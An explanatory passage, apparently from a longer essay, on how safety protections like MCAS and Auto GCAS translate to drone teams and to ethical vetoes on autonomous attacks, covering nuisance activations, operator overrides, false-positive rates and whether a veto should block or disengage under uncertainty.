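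MCAS was supposed to act only in unusual conditions, but it also activated when a false reading made those conditions appear to exist. Making sure that a protection activates only when intended requires testing it with faulty inputs as well as in normal flight.

### Which conditions carry over to robot teams?

Collision and boundary protections for robots can meet the first three conditions fairly well. A search drone can check its height from satellite navigation against a downward-facing rangefinder, take control only when its escape path is about to close, and return control once the drone is clear. In a team, it must also check that the escape will not take it into another drone's path.

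Nuisance activations become a bigger problem as the team grows. If each aircraft has one unwanted activation every 50 flight hours, an operator flying 20 aircraft at once sees one every two and a half hours. A shared error is worse, since a mistake in the terrain map could make every aircraft over the same hillside climb at once.

Interventions are also harder for a remote operator to notice. The operator does not feel the 5 g pull that alerts a fighter pilot, so the display should keep showing the intervention and the reason for it after the manoeuvre ends.

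A remote operator has little use for an override during a one-second manoeuvre if the radio delay and the operator's reaction together take two seconds. The operator has more use for a quick way to switch off a faulty protection, on one aircraft or across the whole team, before it acts again.

### Why legal and ethical vetoes are harder

A legal or ethical veto, such as Arkin's ethical governor, can meet the conditions for visibility and override by displaying its reason and recording who overruled it. Independent sensing is much harder to achieve than with two altimeters, which measure the same physical quantity, because two image classifiers trained on similar pictures may both mistake a civilian for a soldier.

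A narrow trigger is difficult for the same reason. Suppose one command in 100 is unlawful, and a classifier blocks 95 per cent of unlawful commands and 5 per cent of lawful ones. In 10,000 commands, it will block 95 unlawful ones and 495 lawful ones. If operators find that five in six vetoes are mistaken, they will probably start to override them by habit, much as pilots switch off warnings that sound too often.

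The rule that a protection should disable itself under uncertainty suits Auto GCAS, because an F-16 pilot can usually avoid the ground without it. An ethical veto should instead block the attack when it cannot identify the target, as Arkin's design does, because switching itself off would allow the most doubtful attacks. This means accepting more mistaken refusals.

Mistaken refusals are also harder to count. The Air Force could judge its two saves in 2020 from the jets' flight paths and the pilots' condition. To judge a blocked attack, investigators would have to find out who was at the target and what the attack would have done to them, and those people may have left before anyone could check.
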